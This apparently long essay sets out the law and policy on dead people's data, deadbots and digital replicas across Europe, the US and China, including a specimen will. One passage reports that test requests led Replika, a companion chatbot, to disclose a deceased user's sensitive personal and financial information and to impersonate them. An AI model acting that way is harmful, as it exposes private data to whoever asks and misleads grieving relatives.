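An executor may use the dead person's data only to administer the estate, so taking it for a private chatbot could breach their duty. That restriction is useful, but it doesn't bind relatives who aren't executors, such as a daughter who already has messages on her phone.

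Most people never choose what will happen to their data after they die. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech Is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* argues that platforms' default settings, rather than wills or heirs, therefore determine what happens to most digital remains.

### Why access and erasure pull apart

Laws often give the same relatives a right to see a dead person's data and a right to erase them. The two rights have opposite effects on simulation. A son who obtains ten years of his mother's messages has what he needs to build a deadbot. If his sister has the account erased a week later, he still has his copy.

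*Who Owns Our Digital Afterlife?*, a Chronicle of Higher Education article paid for by the University of Birmingham, describes the best-known European case of a family seeking access to a dead relative's account. A 15-year-old girl died in 2012 after a train hit her in Berlin, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to learn whether her death was a suicide. Facebook refused, citing her privacy and that of the people who had written to her. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court sided with the parents. It held that heirs can inherit an account just as they inherit letters and diaries, and that Facebook's terms couldn't override this.

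These parents' wish for an answer is understandable, but the court gave them the whole account, and the same rule would apply to parents who wanted to feed it to a chatbot. A company handling such a request cannot reliably tell which purpose the parents have, and people's purposes can change once they have the data. Someone may ask for messages to understand a death, then think of making a deadbot two years later.

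Erasure can also do harm. A relative who requests it quickly can destroy evidence of abuse, a debt or a promise, along with photographs that others wanted. Erasure is final, whereas a decision about access can wait. This is an argument for letting relatives see specific things, such as the last month of messages, and for having someone other than the heirs decide when to erase the rest.

Chatbot companies seem poorly prepared for either kind of request. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reviews the policies of several services and finds that they mostly handle death at the account level. It also reports test requests made to two chatbots. ChatGPT referred requests for deletion or transfer to the company and declined to impersonate the dead person, but it indicated that anyone with access to the account could delete the history, with no check that the user had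 died. Replika, a companion chatbot, disclosed sensitive personal and financial information and agreed to impersonate the deceased. A chatbot's answers are weak evidence of how its company would handle a formal request, though a grieving relative may well ask the chatbot first. Van Kempen and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

### Deleting the source or controlling the result

In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025) proposes a right to have a dead person's source data deleted. Haneman prefers this to letting people use a will to control whether anyone recreates them, and thinks existing law probably deals well enough with unauthorized commercial recreations.

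Deleting a dead person's data has practical advantages over regulating deadbots. Nobody has to define a deadbot, decide how closely it resembles the person or search a relative's laptop for one. The only question is whether a company still holds the person's messages, and companies already have procedures for deleting living customers' data. Lawmakers also don't have to decide what a widow may say in her husband's voice. Because deletion removes the material before anyone uses it, it also protects against AI that doesn't exist yet.

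The proposed right to have source data deleted doesn't meet the needs of someone like Ines, who wants her children to keep her letters but wants nobody to imitate her. Deleting the letters would take them from her children, but if she leaves them, the right gives her no say in what her children do with them. She would also need a rule about simulation, even if it were hard to enforce. Deletion also can't remove messages on other people's phones or a chatbot that someone has already made. It would help most with data that no one in the family wants, such as location histories and conversations with AI, which make up a large part of what most people leave.

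Cunneen and colleagues want to give people more choices about what happens to their data when they die. They recommend advance directives for data, modelled on the instructions patients leave for medical care, along with data trustees to carry them out and a stronger right to erasure after death. Their other proposals would instead let people allow further use of their data. People could leave data to research with a data donor card, give away or trade their digital remains, or keep a digital twin running.

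France has tried directives, which let people say what should happen to their data after death, but few people know about them. Better publicity might help, though many people put off writing even an ordinary will. Trustees look more promising because they address the conflict of interest that arises when the person asked to delete the data also wants to use it. However, someone has to pay a professional trustee, perhaps for years, and a friend who does the job for free may tire of it or die before it is done.

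The proposed right to trade one's digital remains needs safeguards. A person short of money could sell the right to simulate them after death, and the buyer would have good reason to resist if the seller later changed their mind.

Cunneen and colleagues think that amending the GDPR would be the most effective course for Europe but may be difficult and expensive. A separate EU directive could take years to pass and another two years to become national law. They suggest that courts could extend existing rights to digital remains in the meantime. Recital 27 makes it hard for courts to extend the GDPR itself, so they would be more likely to use human rights law.

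### Privacy that outlasts a person

Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey argued in *Governing Ghostbots* (2023) that post-mortem privacy should let people refuse to become a deadbot, for instance through their wills. Advocates often compare post-mortem privacy to testamentary freedom, the freedom to decide who gets one's property. They reason that if the law carries out a dead man's wishes about his watch, it should give at least as much weight to his wishes about his private messages. Conti (2025) prefers a comparison with the body. The law protects a corpse from unwanted manipulation and sale, and Conti would extend that dignity to the data people leave behind.

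Heirs can sell a watch, so treating a dead person's messages as property could make it easier to sell them to a company that simulates people. Treating the messages like a corpse could make such sales harder, because people normally can't sell a relative's corpse. However, courts have centuries of practice in using property law to decide who gets what.

Harbinja has since helped to write model rules that use both approaches. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Approves Groundbreaking Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* (2026), assets with economic value would pass to heirs in the usual way, while personal digital remains would come under a separate right of access with privacy safeguards. Many accounts contain both, such as an email account that holds the password to a crypto wallet. For these, the rules set out a process to protect privacy and apply the dead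 person's wishes before heirs receive the assets.

The rules also give guidance on deadbots and on the privacy of other people who appear in the data, according to the University of Birmingham's *New Model Rules mark meaningful step towards digital inheritance laws*. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Succession and Access to Digital Remains* notes that the rules would override platforms' contracts if lawmakers adopted them. Until then, they are not binding. The EU also has no general power over inheritance law, so much of the work would fall to each member state.

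### Objections to posthumous control

Historians depend on records whose owners didn't expect strangers to read them. If erasure were automatic, future historians would know about politicians and celebrities from their archives, but about almost nobody else. Strict obedience to the dead can also deprive the living of valuable work. Franz Kafka told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we can read *The Trial* because Brod refused. A donor card would help by letting people who want to be remembered volunteer their records, but historians would still have an unrepresentative sample, made up of people who like the idea of being studied.

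Relatives also have claims to a dead person's data. A mother's messages to her son are part of his life too, and he wrote half the conversation. A rule that let her have them deleted from his phone after her death would take away his memories to protect her privacy. Her claim to control is much stronger for data in her own accounts that nobody else has seen, such as a diary or her chats with an AI. Philosophers still disagree about whether simulating her would wrong her, as opposed to upsetting those who loved her.

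Free speech sets further limits. People write memoirs, satires and novels about the dead, and a broad right for the dead to control their image would let families suppress these works. In *M.L. v. Slovakia*, the mother of a dead priest complained to the European Court of Human Rights about newspaper articles on his criminal past. Cunneen and colleagues explain that the court could consider her claim because the articles affected her own private life. In *Dzhugashvili v. Russia*, brought by Stalin's grandson, the court treated the right to private life as one that relatives can't take over from the dead. Relatives who object to a deadbot would therefore do better to show how it harms them than to make a claim on the dead person's behalf.

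Posthumous rights also cost money to administer, because a company must check that the user is dead, that the person asking has authority and that no sibling has sent the opposite request. Lax checks could let a stranger with a forged death certificate steal or destroy a living person's account, while overly strict ones make families spend months sending translated documents abroad. According to the blog flyingpenguin, deletion may also be unenforceable for an AI system whose parts are spread across many countries. This is a serious problem for trained models, but less so for a mailbox run by a company with an office in Dublin.

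A dead person's account also contains living people's data. According to Chambers & Co's *The Legal Afterlife*, executors and service providers still have GDPR duties towards those people. For example, a friend who told the dead person about an affair never agreed to let the dead person's parents read about it. Under Recital 18, the GDPR's exemption for household use doesn't cover those who provide the means for it. A son's private deadbot may therefore fall outside the GDPR, while the company that hosts it has duties to the friends whose messages he uploaded.

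### When someone leaves no instructions

Most people leave no instructions, so the default matters more than the form. In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in a survey experiment about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends consider using a company's AI service to bring her back as a "virtual android" made from her texts, recordings and images. Participants first rated the plan without knowing Catherine's wishes, then supposed that her parents had agreed to it. Finally, each participant was randomly assigned to learn either that Catherine had agreed while alive or that she had refused.

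| What participants knew | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

Her own decision mattered far more than her parents'. When participants imagined themselves in her place, 59% would have refused and 28% would have agreed. When they imagined themselves as her parents, only 17% would have agreed.

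These figures allow a rough comparison of two legal defaults. Of every 100 people, 59 object to being simulated and 28 would like it. Suppose one in five in each group leaves instructions. If the law forbids simulation without consent, about 22 people who wanted a copy won't get one. If it allows simulation unless the person refused, relatives or friends could copy about 47 people who objected. The first default therefore leads to fewer than half as many mistakes. It also means that the larger group doesn't have to write refusals.

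The survey was small and used only one story, in which a young woman's friends wanted the android. Participants might have felt differently about an 80-year-old widow who wanted to hear her husband's voice. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, even though a few people may want a copy very much while many others object only mildly.

*Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (Arbel and Lopez, 2025) reaches a more permissive conclusion from its own nationwide survey. Respondents broadly supported family-controlled memorials and educational uses, but overwhelmingly opposed commercial or political uses, even by relatives. The paper proposes that courts presume family memorials and educational uses are allowed, and require explicit consent for anything else. The two surveys may disagree less than they seem to, because many people who accept a family memorial may dislike the idea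 of an android ordered by friends.

Harbinja describes a different kind of default, which concerns access to personal remains. If the dead person made no decision, their heirs could see the data. Yet Harbinja's research found that most people would grant access account by account, to people they trust, who aren't necessarily their heirs.

It makes sense to set separate defaults for access, deletion and simulation. Heirs need financial records and usually want photographs, so they could have both. Nobody needs the rest of the data urgently, so companies could keep it closed for a year or two in case of a dispute and then delete it. Simulation could require the person's consent. Without that consent, a family that wanted a deadbot, a chatbot that imitates the dead person, would lose out, but it would still have its photographs, letters and memories.

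### Setting up control in advance

The first step is to use platforms' own tools, which take minutes to set up and, in most of the United States, take precedence over a will. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose up to ten people, decide which data each will receive and have the account deleted afterwards. For example, a parent can leave photos to their children and have their emails erased. The tool takes effect after the account has been inactive for a period the user chooses, from three to eighteen months.

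Apple's Legacy Contact is less precise, because the person chosen can get photos, notes and messages together. Someone who wants a daughter to have the photos but not the messages can copy the photos to a drive and name someone else as the contact. Facebook users can have their account deleted when they die, or choose a legacy contact who can look after a memorial profile but can't read private messages. For chatbots, deleting old conversations now is safest, since a relative with the password can read any that remain.

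The person appointed to handle the data should be someone who doesn't want a deadbot and can stand up to relatives who do. A level-headed friend is often a better choice than a son or daughter. It helps to name a substitute, ask both people first and give each a copy of the instructions. In the United States, the person appointed may also need formal authority as executor, or as a special executor for digital assets alone.

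Instructions for handling personal data after death should deal with reading, keeping, deleting and simulating separately. A general request such as "Respect my privacy" gives an executor almost no guidance. An American will should state whether the executor may see the contents of messages. In France, the best method is to send a specific directive to each important company.

Passwords don't belong in a will, because wills often become public and passwords change. A password manager with emergency access is better. A friend the owner has named requests access, and the manager grants it unless the owner refuses within a set number of days. The key to an encrypted drive should be kept apart from the drive. Someone should keep the dead person's phone contract running until the accounts are closed, since many companies send login codes by text message. If a company has a procedure for deaths,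 the friend should use it instead of logging in as the dead person, which can break the terms of service and, in some countries, the law.

Some people want a copy of themselves, but only on their own terms. They can sign up with a service while alive (one charges about $5,000), but the contract then matters more than anything in a will. Worth's *Generative Ghosts Have Landlords* points out that the company hosting a deadbot is always a third party to the conversation, and that its contract governs what happens when someone stops paying. The lawyer Wellett Potter, in ThePrint's *Would you sign up for an 'AI afterlife'?*, warns that companies may claim ownership of what the copy produces or reserve broad rights to reuse it, and asks what happens to the data if the business closes.

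A contract for an AI copy of a person should name who may talk to the copy, forbid advertising and training on the recordings, and set an end date. It should also require deletion if the company closes or changes hands, and give a named person the right to enforce these terms after the customer dies. Few companies will rewrite their standard terms for one customer, so the realistic options are to choose between services or not sign up. Even a good contract may offer little protection if the company goes bankrupt, so it is safer to give the service only the recordings it needs and keep the originals elsewhere.

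### A specimen instruction

Ines lives in Portugal and has two adult children, Tomás and Clara. Her friend Marta has agreed to look after her data. A local lawyer should check the wording of any such document, and the right-hand column would differ outside Portugal.

| Instruction | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|
| "I appoint Marta Reis to exercise all rights over my personal data after my death, or João Pinto if she cannot. No one else may exercise them." | Yes, against companies. France and Spain also let people name someone. |
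| "My children are to have the drive marked 'Family' and everything on it." | Yes, as an ordinary gift. |
| "Marta is to have my other accounts and stored data erased once the estate no longer needs them." | Partly. Companies must erase private data unless an exception applies, but other people can keep their copies. |
| "I do not allow anyone to use my messages, recordings, images or writing to make a chatbot, avatar or other simulation of me." | Mostly a wish. It guides Marta and may help a relative who goes to court. |
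| "I leave Tomás €10,000 on condition that he neither makes nor commissions such a simulation." | Possibly, if the wording is precise and the money comes from the part of the estate Ines can leave freely. |
| "I ask my friends to keep our conversations out of AI tools." | No. This is only a wish. |

Portuguese law reserves two thirds of the estate for close family, and Ines can't attach conditions to that share, so the money has to come from the remaining third. Such a condition may also cause more bitterness than it prevents.

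Anyone who also wants to rule out emulation can add a refusal of brain preservation. They should tell whoever will arrange the funeral, because the decision about preservation comes within hours or days of death, often before anyone reads the will.

### When the executor wants the chatbot

Suppose Ines makes Tomás her executor and then dies. He misses her badly. He knows she refused to be simulated, but he thinks she would have relented if she had seen how he was coping.

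Tomás first thinks of asking Ines's email provider and a chatbot company for everything they hold on her. Because Ines appointed Marta, only Marta has the right to make that request, and the companies should refuse him. But they may not know about the appointment, so Marta needs to send it to them within days of the death. She asks them to give nobody access, keep what the estate needs and erase the rest. If Ines had appointed no one, her heirs could have exercised her rights. Her written refusal might still have barred Tomás from the data, but he would have been responsible for telling the companies about it.

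Tomás then considers using his position as executor. An executor's job is to carry out the will, so using estate records for something the will forbids would clearly conflict with that duty. Clara could ask a court to remove him as executor. He would then lose control of the estate's papers, but he would still have the letters that Ines left to both children.

He also has nine years of his mother's messages and voice notes on his phone. He doesn't need permission to keep them, and Marta's rights against companies don't apply to him. If he builds a private chatbot at home, data protection law will probably not apply either. But Portuguese law protects a dead person's personality rights and lets close relatives ask a court to act. Clara could rely on this, with the refusal in the will as her best evidence. A judge would have to weigh that refusal against her brother's interest in his own memories,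 and might see little harm in a program that only he uses.

Clara is in a better position if he uploads the messages to a commercial service. Some of the messages are about her, and she is alive, so she can object and ask the company to erase her own data. Marta can send the company a copy of the refusal and ask it to erase the private data about Ines. A company that cares about its reputation may prefer to close the account rather than defend it.

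Before any of this, Marta should talk to Tomás. Ines could have made that conversation easier by writing her son a page about why she didn't want a copy and recording a few stories for him. If he had her reasons in her own words, he would find it harder to believe that she would have changed her mind.

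## Laws against unauthorized digital replicas

Tomás can keep his mother's voice notes, because Marta's rights over Ines's data don't extend to the recordings on his phone. A law against digital replicas would let him keep them but forbid him to publish a clone of her voice. Such laws suit people whose faces and voices are already widely available, since nobody can erase every recording of a famous singer. They offer much less protection against imitations of how someone thinks or writes, and most of them don't apply to a copy that its maker keeps at home.

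### What Denmark would forbid

Denmark has some of the most detailed plans. The culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would add two rights to Danish copyright law. Section 73a would protect everyone, including foreigners, against imitations of their physical characteristics, such as appearance, voice and way of moving. Section 65a would protect performers and other artists who are citizens or residents of the European Economic Area against imitations of their performances. An author could use section 65a against a fake recording of them reading a book aloud, but would have to rely on section 73a against a fake television interview.

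Both sections cover only realistic imitations, meaning ones that people could confuse with the real thing. A portrait drawing would be legal, and so would a lifelike figure with neon green skin and pink eyes. Pointed ears or discreet fangs might not make a lifelike figure different enough to be legal.

Making an imitation would also be legal, as would showing it at a private party. Making it available to the public without consent would be an offence, even if the publisher did not seek to earn money or know that publishing it was wrong. The publisher would have to prove that the person consented, and the consent would have to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person could withdraw consent at any time, but only for future publication, and an actor who consented as part of a contract might still be bound by the rest of it.

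Protection would last for 50 years after the year of the person's death. The ministry reasons that a convincing fake can hurt relatives if it appears soon after a death, but that permanent protection would restrict free expression too much.

Section 73a makes an exception for caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of society or people in power. News media could also show an existing imitation when necessary to report on it. The exception for satire ends when an imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's example is a caricature in which a realistic chief of police encourages vigilante justice. The ministry also says both the picture and the sound should make the joke clear, because people often watch videos with the sound off.

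A person imitated in breach of section 73a could claim compensation, and a court could order the imitation removed from a platform. Courts could also order materials and tools destroyed if they were used mainly to produce illegal copies, which might include a voice model trained for the purpose. Breaking the section would not lead to a prison sentence or a fine.

Denmark's plan for a specific right against deepfakes mainly aims to get fakes taken down without going to court. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, but the person reporting it has to explain why it is illegal. According to Karttunen's *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a specific right would make this easier. The right would apply only in Denmark, as the Danish culture ministry acknowledged when it announced the plan. A platform could therefore block a video for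 Danish users and leave it up for everyone else.

### Whether the Danish law is in force

Denmark's proposed deepfake law has missed two start dates. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the expected date, while the draft that Denmark sent to the European Commission set it at 1 July. In February, the Commission asked for changes. It thought the draft might breach EU rules, make platforms liable for too much and conflict with the EU's AI Act, according to Preiss's *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (2026). On 1 June, IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described the law as a proposal.

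Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing AI copies of people and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had once turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She conceded that satire would be hard to define and wants the courts to decide where it ends.

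*Denmark's unique deepfake law*, by the lawyer Olson (2026), called the Danish bill a law in early December. But even on the minister's timetable it would not yet have taken effect, so it is safest to treat it as a bill until parliament's record shows otherwise. Some details may have changed since the earlier draft, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) confirms that the October bill keeps the exception for satire and its limit for dangerous misinformation.

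Cyprus copied the Danish plan and legislated before Denmark did. In March 2026, its parliament passed a law that protects everyone's physical characteristics, including voice and "behavioural features", for 50 years after death. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* calls it the first law in an EU country to deal with deepfakes through copyright. Unlike the Danish draft's section 73a, it includes criminal penalties. The law uses the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which includes only images, audio and video, so "behavioural features" probably doesn't cover how a person texts.

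### Whether a face should be intellectual property

A Dutch bill, still a proposal in mid-2026, would go further than the Danish one by protecting people for 70 years after death. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects to both in Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*. He argues that copyright exists so that creators can sell permission to use their work. Giving people a similar right over their own faces would treat deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity", although the bills were prompted by the damage deepfakes do to privacy, reputation and public trust. Hugenholtz would deal with those harms through privacy, media or election law. Performers are different, because they already sell their performances and existing law doesn't stop others from imitating those performances.

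Section 73a of the Danish draft would sit in the Copyright Act, although the ministry doesn't regard it as copyright. The ministry considers a face or voice too closely tied to the person for collective licensing, which lets an organisation give permission on behalf of many people at once, so it keeps the section out of that system. People could still agree to transfer the right to use an imitation of them. In much of Europe, by contrast, the traditional rights over one's voice and image can't be transferred and serve mainly to stop others from using them, according to Verfassungsblog.

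People in a strong position can refuse to license a copy of themselves, so a market in licences does them little harm while they are alive. It is more dangerous for people with less power to refuse. *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* gives the examples of a new performer who signs away a permanent, worldwide right to synthetic performances and an employer who claims to own a worker's digital double. After a person dies, their estate could license their image in ways they never authorised. The Dutch bill would limit some of these deals by stopping people from signing over the whole right, except to film or record producers who commission a deepfake.

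Hugenholtz also doubts that new rights are needed. A 2022 study for the Dutch justice ministry found that existing law gave people enough grounds to act against deepfakes, and that the difficulty was enforcing it against anonymous people in unknown places. Denmark's approach addresses part of that problem, because a platform can remove a video without knowing who made it. It won't help against a video that circulates by email or on a website whose owner ignores complaints.

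### The right of publicity in the United States

In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. A federal appeals court named it in 1953, in a dispute between chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players.

Long before generative AI, courts had to decide how far the right extends to imitations. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. An appeals court held in 1988 that Midler could sue, although the advertisement didn't use her name, picture or actual voice. Four years later, the same court let the game show presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown turning letters on a game board. The robot didn't have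 White's face, but viewers immediately knew it was meant to be her.

These cases are encouraging for people worried about AI because they protect more of a person's identity than just their photograph. But both involved a celebrity and an advertisement. An ordinary person whose former colleague makes a chatbot of them for fun usually has no comparable claim.

The right of publicity also varies by state, especially after death. Indiana protects it for 100 years, while some states end it when the person dies. Whether the right survives can depend on where the person lived at the end of their life. In 2012, a federal appeals court held that Marilyn Monroe's estate couldn't claim California's posthumous right because her executors had told tax authorities that she was a resident of New York, which had no such right at the time.

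Since January 2025, California has prohibited producing or distributing a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in a film, recording or similar work without consent from whoever holds the rights. The holder can claim at least $10,000, for up to 70 years after the death. The law exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and documentaries, among other uses. A deceased personality is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, so the law does little for most families.

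New York protects people for 40 years after death, but only if they lived in the state and died after the law took effect in May 2021. Its rule on digital replicas covers professional performers, such as actors, singers and dancers. At first, a company could generally avoid liability by stating clearly that nobody had authorised the replica. An amendment signed in December 2025 gave more weight to consent from the performer's heirs.

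Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's name, photograph, voice and likeness, and its definition of a voice includes simulations. It applies to people who knowingly publish an unauthorised imitation and to those who distribute a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations of a particular person. Unlike most replica laws, it can therefore stop somebody from sharing a voice model before anyone has used it. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists who have signed exclusive contracts with them. The right lasts for ten years after death and then continues for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially. The Act exempts news, commentary, satire and other uses to the extent that the US Constitution protects them as free speech.

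### The federal NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025. It would cover the publication of replicas and products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a valid complaint. The bill would make exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody.

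After death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, if they kept using the person's voice or likeness in public. Families who exploit a dead person's image could therefore keep the right longer than families who leave it alone, which makes sense if the right protects property but not if it protects dignity. Hugenholtz reports that the bill has drawn the same criticism as the Danish and Dutch ones.

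The bill was still pending when Hugenholtz wrote in August 2025. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check its status first. An older federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is narrower. It covers intimate images published without consent, including ones made by AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid notice, according to IP Helpdesk.

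### China's broader rules

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects people's images and applies similar rules to their voices. Others may not make, use or publish a person's image without consent unless an exception applies, such as those for news reporting and teaching. The Code goes further than the Danish draft because it covers making an image, but it does not address simulations that only write text.

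The Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to an AI voice in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a company, which passed the recordings to another company to train a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings didn't give permission to clone the actor's voice, and awarded the actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000).

The Code also protects the dead. A spouse, child or parent can sue over the misuse of a dead person's name, image, reputation or privacy, and other close relatives can sue if none of these survive. The protection has no fixed term and lasts as long as a close relative is alive to claim it. However, relatives are unlikely to sue over a deadbot that they want.

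In April 2026, China's internet regulator also proposed rules for companies that provide digital virtual humans. The draft covers consent from the person imitated and deletion when that person withdraws consent. If adopted in that form, a duty to delete would be more useful than the Danish right of withdrawal, which affects only future publication.

A separate draft on human-like interaction services, published in December 2025, would have barred companies from simulating an elderly user's relatives or other people close to the user. The ban was meant to protect elderly users from manipulation and dependence, so it applied even if the person being simulated had consented. This rule would not have protected someone who had refused to be simulated if the user wasn't elderly. Regulators can change a draft before adopting it, so the final measures may not include this ban.

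### Labels instead of bans

The EU's AI Act leaves most deepfakes legal but requires disclosure. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form computers can detect, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, the Commission published a code of practice on how to meet them, according to *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. In May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual or intimate content without consent.

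Labeling a replica as AI-generated protects the audience, but it doesn't help a widow who doesn't want to hear a machine speak in her husband's voice. Under the Danish draft, a label could even make her position worse, because the draft forbids imitations that people might confuse with reality, and its comments say that a clear label reduces the risk of confusion. Someone who publishes a perfect clone with a prominent "AI-generated" notice might therefore comply with the AI Act and also fall outside section 73a. California's rule on the dead has no general exception for labeled replicas, which helps people who object to the copy itself.

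The disclosure duty also has gaps. The Act's definition of a deepfake leaves out text, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything.

### Three test cases

Three examples of imitation show how much these laws leave out. In the first, a man uses his former partner's messages to build a text-only chatbot, which he talks to alone at home. In the second, a fan publishes new songs in the cloned voice of a dead singer. In the third, a company builds a model of a customer from purchases and chats, uses it to predict which offers the customer will accept, and keeps the model internal.

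| Law | Former partner's chatbot | Dead singer's voice | Company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish proposal | No | Yes, for 50 years, if realistic and not satire | No |
| Cyprus | No | Yes, for 50 years, unless an exception applies | No |
| California's rule on the dead | No | Yes, for 70 years, if the voice had commercial value | No |
| Tennessee | No | Yes, for 10 years or longer with continued use | No |
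| NO FAKES, if passed | No | Yes, for 10 to 70 years | No |
| China's Civil Code | Not as an image or voice | Yes, if a close relative sues | Not as an image or voice |
| AI Act's deepfake rule | No | Requires a label | No |
| GDPR | Only against a company that hosts it | No | Yes |

Digital replica laws don't cover the former partner's chatbot because it has no face or voice, he hasn't published it, and he isn't selling anything. If he runs it through a commercial service, she can ask the company to erase her data, but first she has to find out that the chatbot exists.

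His legal position changes if he uses the chatbot on other people. Denmark's criminal code already makes it a crime to improperly use someone's name, picture or other information to impersonate them, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison. This could apply if he sent the chatbot's messages to her friends as if she had written them. If he gave the chatbot her face and posted the videos, section 73a would apply too. Sexual material is the only case in which Danish law already punishes making a fake as well as sharing it.

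There are good reasons not to ban people from privately using a former partner's messages to build a chatbot that imitates them. People have always reread old letters and imagined conversations with someone who left them, and a court enforcing a ban would have to examine very private behaviour. Still, the former partner wrote those messages to a particular person, not for a machine that would go on answering in the writer's place. A law could respect both interests by leaving private experiments alone but forbidding companies to offer a simulation of a living private person without that person's consent.

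These laws were made for cases like the singer's, but depending on when she died, the same song could be illegal in California and legal in Denmark. Suppose she died in 1980 and the songs come out in 2035. Protection in Denmark would have ended in 2030. Dutch protection would last until 2050, as would California's if its law applied to her estate. New York's law wouldn't protect her because she died before 2021, and protection in Tennessee would depend on whether someone had kept using her voice commercially.

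These rights also protect the singer mainly against strangers. Whoever inherits them can usually approve a clone that she would have hated. In California, the rights can pass through a will or trust, so she can prevent this by leaving them to someone with instructions. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, used a trust to restrict the use of his image for 25 years after his death.

No replica law in the table covers the company's model, though it may affect the customer's life more than the other two. Nobody outside the company sees the model's predictions, so nobody can mistake them for the customer. In Europe, the customer still has the GDPR's rights of access, erasure and objection. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision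 when a lender relies heavily on it, so a company can't always avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. Chi Onwurah's proposed British ban on digital twins made without explicit consent is aimed more directly at this kind of model.

### Treating data as likeness

In *Data as Likeness*, the American legal scholar Zahra Takhshid argues for another way to close the gap, which is to count personal data as a person's likeness. American courts have long let people sue someone who appropriates their name or likeness for his own benefit. If a detailed record of someone's purchases, movements and conversations represents them as a portrait does, a company that profits from it without permission could be liable in the same way. The person suing wouldn't need to show that the company had published anything or copied a face.

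Laws that protect a person's identity as well as their appearance fit how simulations work. Ten years of messages can show how someone jokes, argues and makes decisions, while a photograph shows only what they look like. Vanna White won the right to sue over an ad that used a wig, a gown and a game board because together they identified her, and a person's data can identify them much more precisely.

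Courts have resisted the idea, though. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued because the company sorted them by their spending habits and rented lists of their names to advertisers. An Illinois appeals court rejected the claim, partly because it thought a single cardholder's name had little value and the company created the lists' value by compiling them. That reasoning is weaker for a simulation of one person, because the simulation's value depends on that person's own records. It still has some force for a prediction model trained mostly on data from thousands of other customers.

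The larger problem is that a rule treating all data as likeness would be too broad. Almost every business keeps and benefits from data about its customers, so the rule could make a dentist's appointment book unlawful without a licence. It could also restrict biographers and journalists, who use records to portray people without their permission. A right that people can sell would also face Hugenholtz's objection to the Danish bill, since a company could add a clause to its terms of service demanding a licence to simulate its customers.

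A narrower rule would avoid much of this by treating data as likeness only when someone uses them to simulate a particular person. The appointment book would stay legal, but a company would need consent to build a model that answers as the customer or predicts their choices. Lawmakers would still have to decide how detailed a prediction must be to count as a simulation, because a shop that sends a reminder to everyone who bought printer ink last month is also predicting their behavior.

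## Chatbots of the dead: use, evidence and dispute

Almost no replica laws cover a deadbot that a relative keeps private, so relatives and the companies that serve them mostly decide whether to make one. People disagree about whether such a chatbot helps the mourners who talk to it and whether it can wrong the person it imitates.

### What is on offer

Some services need the person's help while they are alive. HereAfter AI lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Conversations with the Dead*). It has sold subscriptions from about $4 a month. Because it relies on recordings, it can invent little. In 2024, the startup Eternos charged up to $15,000 for an avatar that composed new answers in a clone of the customer's voice. Customers read out 300 phrases for the clone and told stories about their lives.

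Relatives can order other deadbots after the death. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) gives Seance AI and Re;memory as examples of startups that work from old photos, videos, posts and emails. Re;memory at first filmed people for hours before they died and charged $12,000 or more, but a later version needs only a photo and ten seconds of speech. The text-only Project December has charged $10 for about a hundred exchanges. Its customers describe the dead person on a form and add a sample of how they talked. These prices date from different years, and companies change them often.

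The simplest way to make a deadbot is to tell a general chatbot whom to imitate. The Kiriluk model is a much more elaborate version of this approach. Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 deadbot users in China for *Remember You*, and 17 of them had used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot. Rules for deadbot companies would not cover most of these users, because they did not use such a company.

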